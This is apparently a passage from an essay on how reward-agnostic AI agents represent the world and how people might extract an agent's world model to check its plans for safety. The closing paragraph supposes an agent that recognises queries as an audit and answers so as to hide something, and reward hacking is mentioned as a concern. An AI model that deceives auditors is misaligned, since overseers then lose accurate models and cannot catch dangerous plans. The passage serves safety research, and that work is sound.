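Park suggests that training on a divergent task stores new cities in "hidden spaces", parts of the representation that the shared map doesn't use. The evidence is correlational, and the mechanism is unknown. But if the suggestion is right, training on many tasks can produce a readable map without ensuring that later learning updates it. An engineer who monitored only the map would get the position of Atlantis, one of the new cities, wrong, even though the network could answer questions about how far away it was.

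### Content and format

The fourth premise can be false even if an agent has captured the world's structure perfectly. A representation's content is the information it contains, and its format is how it arranges that information. Encrypting an atlas keeps all of its content, but nobody can read it without the key. Neural networks don't deliberately encrypt anything, but tasks that require only the content don't determine its format.

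The number of possible formats grows quickly. With two yes-or-no facts, 8 of the 24 complete labelings gave each fact its own digit. With three facts, there are eight states and 40,320 complete labelings. Only 48 of these, or 1 in 840, give each fact its own digit.

Training favors some of these formats over others, however. Huh and colleagues argue that networks favor simple solutions, and that larger networks do so more strongly. Suppose the robot computes its expected reward as a weighted sum of the two digits in its label. It can easily compute the reward for standing on the right if one digit gives its side of the room, but not if the digits give the lamp's state and the roundabout fact, because no weighted sum of those two gives its side. Tasks about the robot's side and the lamp would therefore push a simple learner toward the format a person would choose.

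That pressure depends on the tasks. If most rewards concerned the roundabout fact, the same preference for simplicity would give that fact its own digit. An agent's practice tasks may differ from human ones in this respect, since any limited set of features acts as a prior over tasks. According to *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025), the linear task descriptions used by successor features and forward-backward (FB) representations correspond to rewards drawn from a Gaussian distribution. In the simplest case, every state gets an independent random reward. In the lamp room, such rewards depend, on average, as strongly on the roundabout fact as on the lamp. An agent that practiced on them would be very general but have no reason to prefer the human description.

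People also have concepts partly because they leave things out. Someone who calls an object a chair ignores most details of its shape, color and position, because they rarely matter for sitting. An agent that must serve every possible reward can't ignore any of them. Vafidis and colleagues similarly say that richer tasks lead to a more fine-grained model of the world. A robot that had to predict how its wheels would grip might distinguish hundreds of floor textures for which people have no names. These distinctions would reflect real structure but would still be hard for people to understand.

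The best reply is that people and agents often do share tasks. Vafidis and colleagues suggest that individuals will develop similar representations if their everyday tasks are similar and varied enough. Huh and colleagues built representations based on which colors appear together in images, and others based on which color words appear together in text. Both roughly reproduced the way people perceive similarities between colors. But people took those photographs and wrote those texts. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers often aim to make AI systems humanlike, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

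Comparisons with the brain support the fourth premise only indirectly. Yamins and Nayebi describe vision networks whose early layers develop edge detectors like those in the visual cortex, and note that better-performing networks also tend to predict brain activity better. But people have no conscious access to their own edge detectors, which neuroscientists had to discover. A network could therefore closely match a person's brain and still contain concepts that the person would need to learn.

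There is little direct evidence about reward-agnostic agents. Interpretability studies of agents with successor features or FB representations seem to be rare, and papers about these methods mostly report performance. Jeen suggests thinking of the backward vector B(s) as a summary of the possible routes to state s. This would be a fairly natural way to organize places, but it describes the vector as a whole, and the individual components have no fixed meaning. Among goal-reaching agents, the deep contrastive networks learned values that reflected a maze's layout, but this doesn't show which concepts the networks used to compute those values.

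### Extracting a model to check plans

Richens and colleagues propose a way to use an agent's world model without understanding its internal format. Several proposals for AI safety depend on an accurate model of the world to predict what a plan would do before an agent carries it out. One worry is that agents trained without an explicit model will become capable in environments that people can't model themselves. If people can infer the environment's transition probabilities from a sufficiently capable agent's choices, they could use the resulting model to check the agent's plans. The model's guaranteed accuracy would improve as the agent became more capable over long horizons, where Richens and colleagues also expect problems such as reward hacking to become important.

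The method has some advantages over looking inside the network. It needs only the agent's choices, so it works even if the developer keeps the weights secret. Interpretability researchers usually fit a probe that reads the state of the world, such as the position of the pieces in a board game, from a network's activity. They then alter that activity to see whether the network behaves as if the world had changed. It can be unclear whether the world model is in the network or partly in the probe, and a new agent may need a new probe. But a probe may find knowledge that an agent fails to act on because it plans badly.

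The extracted table is readable largely because the investigator supplies the labels. The investigator decides what counts as a state, then asks how likely an action is to lead from one state to another, so the answers use the investigator's categories, whatever categories the agent uses. They also describe the world. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they are not trying to recover the agent's subjective model, the one it uses to choose its actions.

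The same procedure can recover something like the agent's subjective model if we assume that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs. Suppose the lever opens the gate 70 percent of the time but the robot believes the figure is 60 percent. With ten pulls, the robot will switch from blue to red at k = 6, and the investigator will recover its belief of 0.6. The recovered model would help predict what the robot will do, but a plan checked against it could fail because the model includes the robot's error.

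The method is still far from usable on a realistic agent, and Richens and colleagues call for scalable extraction algorithms. By Nayebi's account, their proof requires a number of queries proportional to the number of tries, times the number of actions, times the square of the number of states. With 25 tries, 5 actions and 20 states, that means about 50,000 queries. With a million states, it means roughly 100 trillion or more. Richens and colleagues suggest trying the method on existing agents that accept goals written in temporal logic, a formal language for sequences of events, and using the results to find faults in the agents' behavior.

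Safety checks also depend on rare events, which the extraction recovers poorly. Suppose one kind of step causes an accident 1 percent of the time, but the extracted table gives the chance as 0. A plan with 50 such steps would look safe, although it would cause at least one accident about 40 percent of the time. To guarantee an error of at most 0.001 for that step, the general bound requires goals almost 20,000 stages deep, even for an optimal agent.

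The investigator's labels can also leave out something important. If the label "the lever" covers both a good and a bad condition that the investigator doesn't know about, the table gives only their average, and a plan may be safe in one condition and dangerous in the other. Even a complete table doesn't mark which states are harmful, so people still have to specify what the plan must avoid.

Finally, the investigator may recover a wrong model if the agent doesn't pursue the query goals competently, as Lu and colleagues showed. The same problem would arise if the agent recognized the queries as an audit and chose its answers to hide something. To detect the error, the investigator would need independent measurements of at least some transitions.
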